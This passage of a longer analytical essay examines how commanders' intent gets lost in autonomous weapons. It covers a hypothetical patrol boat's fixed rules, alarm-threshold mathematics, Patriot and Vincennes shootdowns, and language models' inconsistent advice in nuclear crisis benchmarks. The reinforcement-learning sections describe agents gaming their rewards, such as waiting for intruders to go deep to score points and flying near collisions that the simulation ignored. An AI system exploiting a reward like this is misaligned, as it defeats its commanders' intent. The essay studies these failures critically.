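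The order then goes to engineers, who have to write a specification. They can't build a detector for "unauthorised" or "provocation", so they use position, seconds of silence and distance, which the boat's sensors can measure. "Minimum force" becomes a shot at the engine instead of the hull. The specification leaves out provocation because nothing on the boat can measure it.

A programmer has to answer questions that the specification leaves open, such as whether a burst of static or a message in another language counts as a reply. The programmer must also decide whether the clock restarts if the vessel leaves the zone after 50 seconds and comes back. Each of these decisions affects who gets shot at, and the commander will probably never hear about any of them.

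The boat's behaviour also depends on how the rule interacts with the rest of the software. Suppose a navigation program steers the boat towards unknown vessels to get a better camera image. The engineers who wrote "comes within 500 metres" were picturing an intruder that approaches, but the code only measures distance. A fishing boat at anchor in the zone could therefore meet the last condition because the patrol boat had approached it. CNAS warns that even rule-based systems can be so complex that users don't know what the systems will do in some situations.

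Testing may not catch this, because testers usually compare a system's behaviour with its specification. If the specification mentions only the distance, a boat that closes in on an anchored vessel and shoots it passes the test. To see the failure, a tester would have to compare the boat's behaviour with the commander's intent, which by then may exist only in an old order and in her memory.

Some researchers are trying to connect commanders and machines more directly. Hepworth and colleagues describe JSwarm, a language for guiding swarms of robots that borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Aboriginal Australian language. They see it as an initial bridge between the phrasing of military doctrine and a form that a computer can process. A better language would remove some of the programmer's guesswork, but it wouldn't help with anything the commander assumed but never stated.

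### Why more rules don't close the gap

The natural fix is for the navy to add exceptions, so that the boat does not shoot at a vessel with nets in the water, a vessel showing a distress signal, a marked government ship, or anything at all during peace talks. These exceptions are sensible and would have spared the first three vessels in the table.

Exceptions also bring new problems. The boat has to detect each one, even at night and in bad weather, and an attacker can fake one by hanging nets over the side or lighting a flare. Exceptions can also conflict. If a rival coast guard ship is on fire but is carrying armed men who intend to board the patrol boat, the designers need another rule for which fact matters more. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million. Most of those combinations will never occur or won't matter, but the designers have to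 guess which ones will occur and matter.

Wood and Rebera think that adding rules would not be enough, because people with good judgement see what a situation calls for in a way that is hard to write down. They add that if these abilities could be codified, engineers could build them into the machine and probably would. That inference seems hasty, because engineers leave out many things they could codify, for lack of money or time or because nobody thought of them. A machine can also learn patterns in training that nobody wrote down as rules.

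But the patrol boat has the same problem whether or not they are right. Even if someone could turn every good decision into a rule afterwards, the navy would need the rule before that night. Horowitz and Scharre make this more modest point when they write that commanders cannot anticipate every situation their forces may meet in a contested area.

The researcher Kate Devitt, whose proposal Hepworth and colleagues summarise, accepts that the instructions must come early and suggests a way to make them better. Commanders would write "advanced control directives" for a range of scenarios, modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. This would improve on a single rule because commanders would have to think through cases like the drifting ship. But when something happens that a patient didn't foresee, doctors and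 relatives are there to interpret the document, while the patrol boat has nobody on board to interpret the commander's directives.

### When training replaces the rules

Engineers could also train the boat instead of writing rules for it. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions in a simulation, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to increase that score. The engineers write the reward rather than the behaviour itself. A computer has to be able to calculate the reward, so it is a measurable substitute for what the commander wants.

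Suppose the boat earns ten points for every intruder it disables and none for a vessel that turns back at the first warning. Training could then produce a boat that waits quietly until intruders are deep inside the zone, because it scores only by disabling them. The commander would have preferred that they turn back at the first warning.

A substitute can also work well on average and fail in rare cases. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* warns that a system which optimises such measures could ignore uncommon situations, with lethal results in military use. Suppose one in 10,000 of the patrol boat's simulated encounters involves a ship in distress, and shooting at it loses 100 points. The mistake then lowers the average score by only 0.01 points per encounter. An admiral might lose her job over that one ship, but training for a higher average score would do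 almost nothing to teach the software to recognise ships in distress.

### The AI pilots that flew straight at their opponents

Air combat is a public example because researchers have described both the rewards and the behaviour. In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered AI agents that flew simulated F-16 fighters in close-range gun battles. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that the winner, Heron Systems' Falco, then beat an Air Force instructor pilot, call sign Banger, by five fights to none.

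Falco turned towards its opponent at once and took shots that human pilots avoid. In its earlier fights against other AI agents, it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision before veering away, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Training rules require American pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and restrict head-on shots, but the simulation did not include those rules. Banger thought that years of following them had made him reluctant to fly into positions that the AI could exploit.

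CNAS attributes the unusual tactics of such agents to their ability to take greater risks with themselves. The rewards help to explain where that ability comes from. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the scoring that the simulator supplied to every team. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, between 500 and 3,000, the damage per second was

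(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

so it rose from nothing at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500. The simulator's reward counted only the damage an agent did to its opponent. Its own survival mattered because an agent that lost all its health could do no more damage. A near miss cost nothing.

This reward was too sparse to train on, since an untrained agent might never point its nose at the target and so never score. Teams could add smaller rewards for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who organised the trials, warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that these added rewards often encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". They preferred to train their own agents on a series of gradually harder tasks.

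Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second and also beat a human pilot 5–0, shows how much the added rewards shape behaviour. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) describes how the agent switched between three separately trained behaviours. One tried to get into position behind the opponent. A second, the "aggressive shooter", took shots from the side or head-on even when they would probably miss, and a third, the "conservative shooter", held a good position and accepted a lower score. All three used the same kind of network and received the same information about the fight, and differed only in their rewards.

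A designer can even calculate how much risk a reward encourages. In *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), another air-combat simulation, an agent gains 200 points for shooting down an enemy and loses 200 for being shot down. Suppose that every fight ends with one aircraft destroyed, that avoiding a fight scores zero, and that the simulation's smaller rewards don't matter. If the agent wins with probability *p*, a kill is worth *K* and a loss costs *L*, then fighting pays on average when

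*p* > *L* / (*K* + *L*)

If the reward for a win and the penalty for a loss are both 200, the agent should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 50 per cent. If the designer raises the penalty to 1,800, it should fight only above 90 per cent, and if the penalty is lowered to 50, it should fight whenever its chance is above 20 per cent. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly sets one penalty so high that an agent which destroyed two opponents and then hit the boundary of the area would finish with a negative score.

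Hepworth and colleagues consider risk acceptance well suited to machines, because a machine can quantify risk and choose accordingly. The calculation only partly supports this, because the machine can estimate *p* but people have to supply *K* and *L*, and the right values depend on the political situation. During peace talks, shooting down a rival's aircraft may be the worst outcome for the commander. An agent that still counts it as 200 points will treat it as a success, even if its designer has made it very cautious about its own survival.

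The simulator's scoring can't fully explain Falco's style, because Falco also had perfect information about both aircraft, which no real fighter has, and Heron trained it against 102 agents with a variety of reward structures. It is also unclear whether the head-on attacks went against anyone's intent. Banger told Aviation Week that in real combat he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that shot, and a commander with cheap uncrewed aircraft might want them to take risks that she would forbid a pilot to take. So although the trial is good evidence that agents exploit whatever their designers leave out, it is much weaker evidence that they will act against a commander's intent in war.

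Designers can add what they initially left out. Heron's early agents flew below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations. After the company focused on the problem, Falco stayed above the limit even when Banger took the last fight to low altitude. DARPA's early simulations also had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Engineers later added them, before AI flew dogfights in a real jet, a modified F-16 called the X-62A.

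In September 2023 that jet flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off. According to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Officials kept the win–loss record secret, so it is unclear how much of Falco's advantage remained after the caution was added.

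These results suggest that a trained agent need not be reckless. But software can measure distance, altitude and structural load, and experts knew in advance that all three mattered. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team also trained and tested the agents on combat training rules and clear avenues of fire, which are harder but still concern how to fight. In a planned dogfight, somebody has already decided that the aircraft should fight, whereas the officer who meets a coast guard ship during peace talks has to decide whether to fight at all.

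AI flight has since moved beyond a single test aircraft. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an ordinary fleet F-16, with a pilot on board to monitor it. By September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described AI mock dogfights within visual range as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. At that distance no pilot can see the other aircraft and wonder what it is doing there. James Valpiani, the programme's manager in July, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust combat AI in the confusion of modern war.

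### People defy intent as well

A defender of the patrol boat could reply that human crews are unreliable. Officers misread their orders, ignore them or show off, and tired sailors panic. Soldiers have killed prisoners to avenge their friends, against their commanders' intent. Horowitz and Scharre accept much of this. They note that national leaders have imperfect control over their forces, and that AI systems are free of fear, loss aversion and the tendency to stick with a failing course.

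For some tasks this is a strong argument. After three weeks in which rival boats have shone lasers at it and cut across its bow, a human crew may want an excuse to shoot, while an uncrewed boat will apply the same 60-second rule on the last night as on the first. If the rule suits the situation, applying it consistently protects the rival's sailors and the commander's policy, and a navy would be wrong to compare the boat only with an ideal officer.

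The comparison changes when the rule doesn't suit the situation. Fear makes some officers shoot too early, but fear of starting a war is one reason others wait. Banger lost five simulated fights because of his discomfort, but in peacetime the same discomfort keeps real pilots from colliding. CNAS counts it as an advantage in a crisis that a person may disregard guidance that no longer seems to apply. A captain who sees smoke and men in the water will ignore an order to shoot at silent ships, and her admiral will probably approve. But the same freedom lets another captain ignore a ceasefire, so an armed force can't allow useful disobedience without also risking the harmful kind.

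Which is worse will vary with the task, and the dogfighting trials don't settle the question, because they compared people and machines on flying and shooting. Taking the crew off the boat doesn't rule out revenge either, because people still choose the system's settings. If the rival sank a supply ship, an angry admiral could cut the 60-second limit to ten seconds, and the boats would keep applying the new limit after he had calmed down, until somebody remembered to change it back.

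## What a fixed rule does with an ambiguous situation

Like the patrol boat, the frigate can measure distance and silence but not hostility. Its officer and its software both have to infer hostility from signs that an airliner and an attacker can both show. A system with a fixed rule still has to match those signs to one of its available responses.

### From a score to a shot

A classifier is software that sorts objects into categories. The frigate's classifier might combine all the radar data on an aircraft into a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for aircraft that more closely resemble the attackers in its training data. The designers then pick a threshold, say 0.9, and attach a response to it, so that the system fires at an aircraft that scores 0.91 but does nothing if the score is 0.89.

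The score contains some information about how doubtful the case is, and the threshold discards it. The system fires the same missile at an aircraft that scores 0.91 as at one that scores 0.999. An officer could choose a milder response to the more doubtful aircraft, but the system has only the responses its designers attached to the score.

Lowering the threshold makes the system miss fewer attacks but produce more false alarms (harmless events classified as attacks), and raising it does the reverse. As long as some airliners look like attackers on radar, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

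In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls the firing algorithms of the Patriot air-defence system "brittle" because they can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He is an engineering psychologist with the US Army who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In his account, the operators have to handle these situations, provided they have the time and skill.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

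Suppose the frigate's system raises an alarm for 99% of hostile aircraft and for only 1% of harmless ones. An officer who hears the alarm may think that the aircraft is 99% likely to be hostile. The right figure depends on how many of the aircraft in the area are hostile in the first place. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, takes this into account:

P(hostile, given an alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

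Here *d* is the share of hostile aircraft that set off the alarm, *f* is the share of harmless aircraft that do, and *p* is the share of all aircraft that are hostile.

Suppose a system detects 99% of hostile aircraft and raises a false alarm for 1% of the others. In peacetime, perhaps one aircraft in 10,000 is hostile. The system will almost certainly detect it but will also raise about 100 false alarms, so an alarm is only about 1% likely to be real. In a war, after the airlines have stopped flying, half of the aircraft might be hostile. Out of 10,000 aircraft, the system would then detect 4,950 of the 5,000 hostile ones and raise 50 false alarms. An alarm would be 99% likely to be real, even though the system is as accurate as before.

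A second alarm helps much more if it comes from a sensor that fails for different reasons. Each alarm in this example multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, because a hostile aircraft is 99 times as likely as a harmless one to set it off. Starting from one in 10,000, two independent alarms make an attack about 50% likely, and three make it about 99% likely. American nuclear warning relies on the same principle. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) reports that the United States requires two independent sensing methods, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm a missile attack. If the sensors share a fault, or if the second operator has already heard the first one's report, the extra alarm adds much less evidence.

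### How sure is sure enough

Even a correct probability doesn't settle whether to fire. Let *q* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile. If the ship fires, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, at a cost of C(wrong shot). If it holds fire, it makes a mistake with probability *q*, at a cost of C(missed attack). Firing has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *q*) × C(wrong shot) < *q* × C(missed attack)

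and rearranging this gives the threshold:

*q* > C(wrong shot) / (C(wrong shot) + C(missed attack))

If a wrong shot and a missed attack are equally bad, the ship should fire when the probability of an attack is above 50%. If a wrong shot is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%.

A ratio of 50 puts a crew at great risk, because a captain who follows it will hold fire even when an approaching aircraft is 97% likely to be attacking. Whether that risk is justified depends on what a wrong shot would cause. If it could start a war between nuclear powers, even 50 might be too low.

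The ratio is different again for a machine with nobody on board. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the analyst Larry Lewis, who recommends "tactical patience": an uncrewed system can hold fire, move closer and look again, because its owner risks only a machine. A missed attack does less harm in this case, so the formula gives a higher threshold for firing. That higher threshold is not suitable for an uncrewed boat guarding a crewed ship, because more than the boat is at risk.

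The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. The ship can usually wait before deciding whether to fire, and waiting often brings more evidence, so the threshold applies in full only at the last moment when a shot would still work.

### When politics changes and the threshold doesn't

The share of aircraft that are hostile and the harm each of the two mistakes would do depend on politics, and radar measures neither. The table shows the same alarm, with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, in four situations with invented shares and levels of harm.

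| Situation | Share of aircraft that are hostile | Chance that an alarm is real | Cost of a wrong shot, compared with a missed attack | Certainty needed to fire | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patrol | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50 times | 98% | Hold |
| Crisis, after a threat | 1 in 100 | 50% | 50 times | 98% | Hold |
| Open war, no airliners flying | 1 in 2 | 99% | Equal | 50% | Fire |
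| Ceasefire talks | 1 in 10 | 92% | 50 times | 98% | Hold |

If engineers set the frigate's system for open war, so that it fires on a single alarm, about 99 of every 100 aircraft it shot down on an ordinary patrol would be harmless. If they set it for an ordinary patrol instead, it would fire only on evidence about 500,000 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless aircraft, and in a war it would fail to fire in nearly every attack.

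During the ceasefire talks, an alarm is 92% likely to be real. That probability would easily justify firing in open war, but the ship should hold fire because a wrong shot now would do so much more harm.

Officers could adjust the threshold, using different settings for peace, crisis and war. Navies already do something similar when they revise their rules of engagement. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). These emphasised that a ship did not have to wait for someone to shoot at it. Adjustable settings would be an improvement, but somebody would have to change them in time, and each setting would apply to every aircraft within range, regardless of what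 an officer knew about any one of them.

### What a person can add

An officer may know that tonight's flight from the capital is running late, or that the other side's air force often stages a provocation on national holidays. The officer can wait, even if only for ten seconds, or ask the other side by calling the airport the aircraft came from. The officer may also think of a response that nobody listed, such as turning the frigate away. An airliner will keep to its route, while an attacker will probably turn to follow, so the turn can make it much clearer which one the aircraft is without anyone firing.

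The best-known use of outside knowledge was in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles, five by most accounts. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, suspected a malfunction. According to Depp and Scharre, he did so because the number was suspiciously low and early-warning radars had not picked up the missiles. They write that he correctly reported a malfunction.

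Accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false or never reported it at all. Reporting his doubts would have been part of his job, but keeping a missile warning to himself would have meant overriding everyone above him on a guess. He could not launch anything in either case. If he had reported an attack, other people would still have had to decide within minutes whether to retaliate.

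Bayes' rule can express Petrov's first reason. Suppose that only one real American attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all malfunctions would show so few. Seeing so few missiles then multiplies the odds of a malfunction by 50. Designers could write a rule that discounts warnings of small attacks, but an enemy could exploit it, just as it could exploit the patrol boat's exceptions.

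### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Hostile contacts were rare during the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It put the ratio at 4,000 friendly to one enemy. If 1% of those sorties had set off a false alarm, Patriot crews would have faced about 410 false alarms and nine real attacks.

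Patriot did far better than that, shooting down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Its rate of misjudgment was even lower, because several batteries could observe the same flight and the board put the possible observations in the millions. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements in total, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. Ding, in *Machine Failing*, counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements. The third is one in which Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery, so the two counts probably agree.

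The system's record can be defended on average, but that average combines nine well-founded shots with two bad ones, and the crews had to decide about each contact separately. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and the coalition feared chemical warheads. By the threshold formula, shots that are right nine times out of 11 are worth taking if downing a friendly aircraft is less than four and a half times as bad as letting a missile through.

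The first mistaken shot destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. The aircraft's identification system had failed, and its crew did not know. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), these criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only the known threat from Iraq. The battery also lacked a set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules of engagement and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

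The software had correctly applied criteria that didn't suit the situation, and the people in charge of it added no judgment of their own. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft once its flight path changed, so a short delay might have saved it.

Commanders then tried to build in a delay by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks they wanted a "second look" at each target. On 2 April (date from The Register, 2004), radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare for a shot, but they were in automatic mode, and the first available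 launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor followed its own seeker to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Brookings relays a different version from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, in which an operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Depp and Scharre's statement that people were in the loop for both shootdowns fits this version better than it fits Hawley's. The accounts differ on whether the last step was a person's approval or an automatic launch, but in both the extra human check failed.

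An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Firing readily made sense there, because in a nuclear war nearly everything on the radar at that height would be hostile, and one missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot operated much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where neither condition could be taken for granted.

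### When test results no longer apply

The army had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the system encountered thousands of friendly aircraft instead. When a trained model is used in conditions that differ from those in its training, researchers call the difference a distribution shift. The mix of objects can change, as it did for Patriot, and so can their appearance.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) treats failure in unfamiliar conditions as a structural weakness of AI weapons. One of its examples is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A model trained on many kinds of terrain can still fail in the tropics if its developers test it only in temperate Europe, because each adjustment fits it more closely to the European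 tests. Models may fail because of differences that a person would consider irrelevant.

These examples are scenarios from a position paper, not measurements from weapons in use. The weakness is well documented in civilian AI, but armed forces rarely publish error rates for their targeting software, so it is hard to know how large the effect is in any particular weapon.

A modest shift from the training data can make an alarm much less reliable. When one aircraft in 100 is hostile, the frigate's alarm has a 50% chance of being real. If airlines in the region switch to a new model of aircraft that was not in the training data, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%, that chance falls to 17%, but the officer's display looks the same as before.

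A score can also look like a probability without being one. Engineers call a score calibrated if, for example, 97% of the objects that score 0.97 belong to the category. They can check this only with the objects they have. A classifier that must divide its confidence between tanks, trucks and buses might give a combine harvester 0.97 as a tank because it looks even less like a truck or a bus. Calibration also depends on the mix of objects in the test. If a score of 0.99 meant a 99% chance of being hostile when half the test objects were hostile, the same score means a chance of about 1% in a place where one object in 10,000 is hostile.

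One remedy is to let the system abstain, so that it neither fires nor dismisses a contact but refers it to a person. Suppose that asking costs *R*, which covers the delay and the chance that the person gets it wrong. Abstaining is then the cheapest choice when

*R* / C(missed attack) < *q* < 1 − *R* / C(wrong shot)

If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are each ten times as bad as asking a person, the system should refer every contact that is between 10% and 90% likely to be hostile. If wrongly firing is 500 times as bad as asking, the system should fire by itself only when the contact is more than 99.8% likely to be hostile. The range for referral narrows as time runs out, because asking about a missile that will hit in eight seconds may be almost as bad as ignoring it.

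A system decides whether to abstain using the same score that may be wrong. If it fires above 0.9 and scores the combine harvester higher than that, it won't refer the decision to anyone. Developers can add a separate check on whether an object resembles anything in the training data, but some unfamiliar objects will pass that too. Referring a decision also requires someone to be available to answer. The drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack apparently had no radio link, so they could have abstained only by turning away or crashing somewhere empty, and their designers would have had to choose that default in advance.

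The US Army later adopted something like abstention for Patriot. According to an army manual that Brookings cites, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire, but they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This rule alone would probably not have saved either of the aircraft lost in 2003, because Patriot had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

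### The crew of the USS Vincennes

Referring doubtful contacts to people makes sense only if people handle them better. On 3 July 1988 an American crew did worse than its own computer. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airlines and the Iranian military. The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and Captain Will Rogers had less than five to decide whether to fire, not much more than the officer on the invented frigate had. His ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people aboard the airliner.

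The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and controls weapons, had collected accurate data showing the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* adds that they thought the slow aircraft was flying at fighter speed. They had already labelled it an F-14 fighter, partly because of a military identification signal that didn't come from the airliner. The US Department of Defense report suggests that the signal came from another aircraft, since the operator had left the equipment set to the range of the airfield. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

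Three people supported the officer who reported the descent. Investigators couldn't establish whether the three had reached that conclusion independently. If they had only repeated what they heard, their agreement added almost no evidence.

Background knowledge had led Petrov to suspect a false alarm, but it led Rogers to suspect an attack and made his error more likely. His crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an unusual attack around the 4 July weekend. The flight also took off 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure and flew three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, where Rogers expected airliners to be.

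Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the misread altitude determined the decision to fire. The aircraft could have attacked even from its true height of more than 13,000 feet, he reasoned, and it was flying straight at the ship without answering warnings. He concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably and that Iran bore most of the blame. Crowe was judging his own service, so his verdict deserves some caution. But if he was right about the altitude, the crew would still have shot down the aircraft and killed the 290 people on board even if it had read its data correctly.

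Ding blames the design of Aegis more than the crew. The displays didn't show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out during a battle by comparing successive readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pushed for a display of this in the 1970s. Ding also describes a possible mix-up in which Aegis gave the airliner a new track number while the crew kept asking about the old one, which by then belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Crowe accepted part of this criticism, since he recommended looking at ways to display "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screen.

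A better display might have prevented the misreading. The misreading is still evidence against relying on people, because a few lines of code can compare two altitudes unaffected by fear or fatigue. It is much weaker evidence for a fixed rule, because following the frigate's 30-kilometre rule would also have destroyed the airliner. A rule that spared every climbing aircraft in a civil corridor would have saved it, but an attacker could also exploit that rule.

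### When human judgement helped

Another American warship, the USS Sides, was tracking the same airliner. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the Sides crew judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired. If that is right, two crews reached opposite conclusions about the same aircraft. Two ships with the same classifier and the same data would both have fired or both have held fire. Because people can judge the same situation differently, their errors are less predictable, but someone else may notice a mistake and object in time. Identical software repeats a mistake in every battery that meets the same conditions, although engineers who find the cause can correct it everywhere.

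Correcting these problems has been difficult. The army changed Patriot's procedures after 2003 and taught crews to question the system's labels, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not go as planned.

A change in conditions also affects people. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had practised on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. According to an American audit that Ding cites, crews in tests of Aegis before 1988 could guess the direction, timing and type of the next threat. Neither the practice nor the tests resembled the few minutes in which crews had to decide whether to fire.

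The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control. Hawley supports closer oversight but doubts that people can provide it by watching a screen. An American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley adds that operators who controlled the system too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. Ding doubts that even experienced operators would have had the time or information to overrule Patriot in 2003.

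Human judgement can fail without any automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a battle, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one direction. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software which flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make lethal decisions in ground combat. He is more willing to trust autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where he expects less clutter. The Patriot and Vincennes cases cast doubt on that distinction, because all three aircraft were shot down in flight.

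Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases. Petrov is famous because he was right, and investigators study shootdowns because something went wrong. When an operator correctly overrules an alarm, or wrongly ignores one, there is usually no public record.

These cases do give some idea of what a person needs to help. Petrov had a second source that could contradict the satellites, and he could express doubt without having to decide whether to fire. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship could also go back to the original intelligence. The people who fired on the Tornado had a minute, a label from one system and almost no contact with anyone who could correct it. The correct altitude was available on Rogers's ship, but he was in a gun battle, and what he knew about Iran made the wrong reading easy to believe. Software would have read the altitude better than his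 crew did, but someone still had to judge how likely an attack was that morning, and how much worse it would be to destroy an airliner than to let a fighter come closer.

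## Whether language models remove the inflexibility

In their 2021 argument, Horowitz and Scharre assumed that machines couldn't understand broad guidance. Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, so an officer can give one the whole order, the reasons for it and the morning's news, and ask what to do about a silent vessel.

### What a language model can do with an order

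A language model in charge of the patrol boat could have responded in ways the fixed rule could not. Its training text contains many accounts of sailors rescuing people, so nobody would have needed to write a rule about rescue. When the boat met the drifting ship, the model could have suggested going closer with a searchlight, since a vessel without power can't answer a radio. When the peace talks began, the commander could have told the model in one sentence instead of asking engineers for a new exception.

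There is some evidence that models use context in this way. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in which a state had to choose from a short list of actions. In a sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. When the researchers added "None of the above" to some questions, the models rejected the list in 40 of 136 answers, though they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

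A language model can apply an order that contains a word such as "provocation", which the patrol boat's engineers had to leave out, but it has to settle on a meaning for the word before it can recommend anything. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how models do this with disputed terms such as "hate speech" and "incitement". According to the paper, a model must often pick one meaning to be useful, but doing so can cause harm where people had reasons to leave the meaning open. A commander, for example, may leave "provocation" vague so that the officer on the spot can judge what counts.

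*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that software which interprets rules takes over some of the authority to make moral and legal choices. Such software also makes mistakes harder to trace. After the patrol boat fired on a fishing vessel, an inquiry could at least read the rule and find out who had approved it. A language model interprets the rules at the time, might interpret them differently the next night, and may produce an explanation that isn't the real cause of its choice. Its interpretation can also sound authoritative when it is wrong, as the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship did.

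### The same question asked five times

Unlike a fixed rule, a language model may answer the same question differently each time, because it chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Jensen and colleagues measured the effect by asking each model every version of their questions five times, producing about 380,000 answers. They shuffled the options each time and set the temperature to 1. In the scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. All five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for 11% the answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear threat or strike.

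An officer who asks a language model once sees one fluent answer and can't tell that the next answer might be different. Asking several times would help, because the spread of answers gives a rough idea of how doubtful the case is. But answers that agree with each other aren't necessarily safe. Google's Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

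The answers also depended on which state the model was advising. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea but only 10% for the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. The researchers also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for two other models, but made no significant difference for the remaining five.

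The multiple-choice format probably isn't the cause of the inconsistency. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), models wrote their own answers, and these also changed when the researchers reworded the question or repeated it.

People are inconsistent too, and two officers might well disagree about a crisis. One officer who answered the same question five times in an hour would probably not move between doing nothing and making a nuclear threat, but Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to test this against.

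### The first simulations

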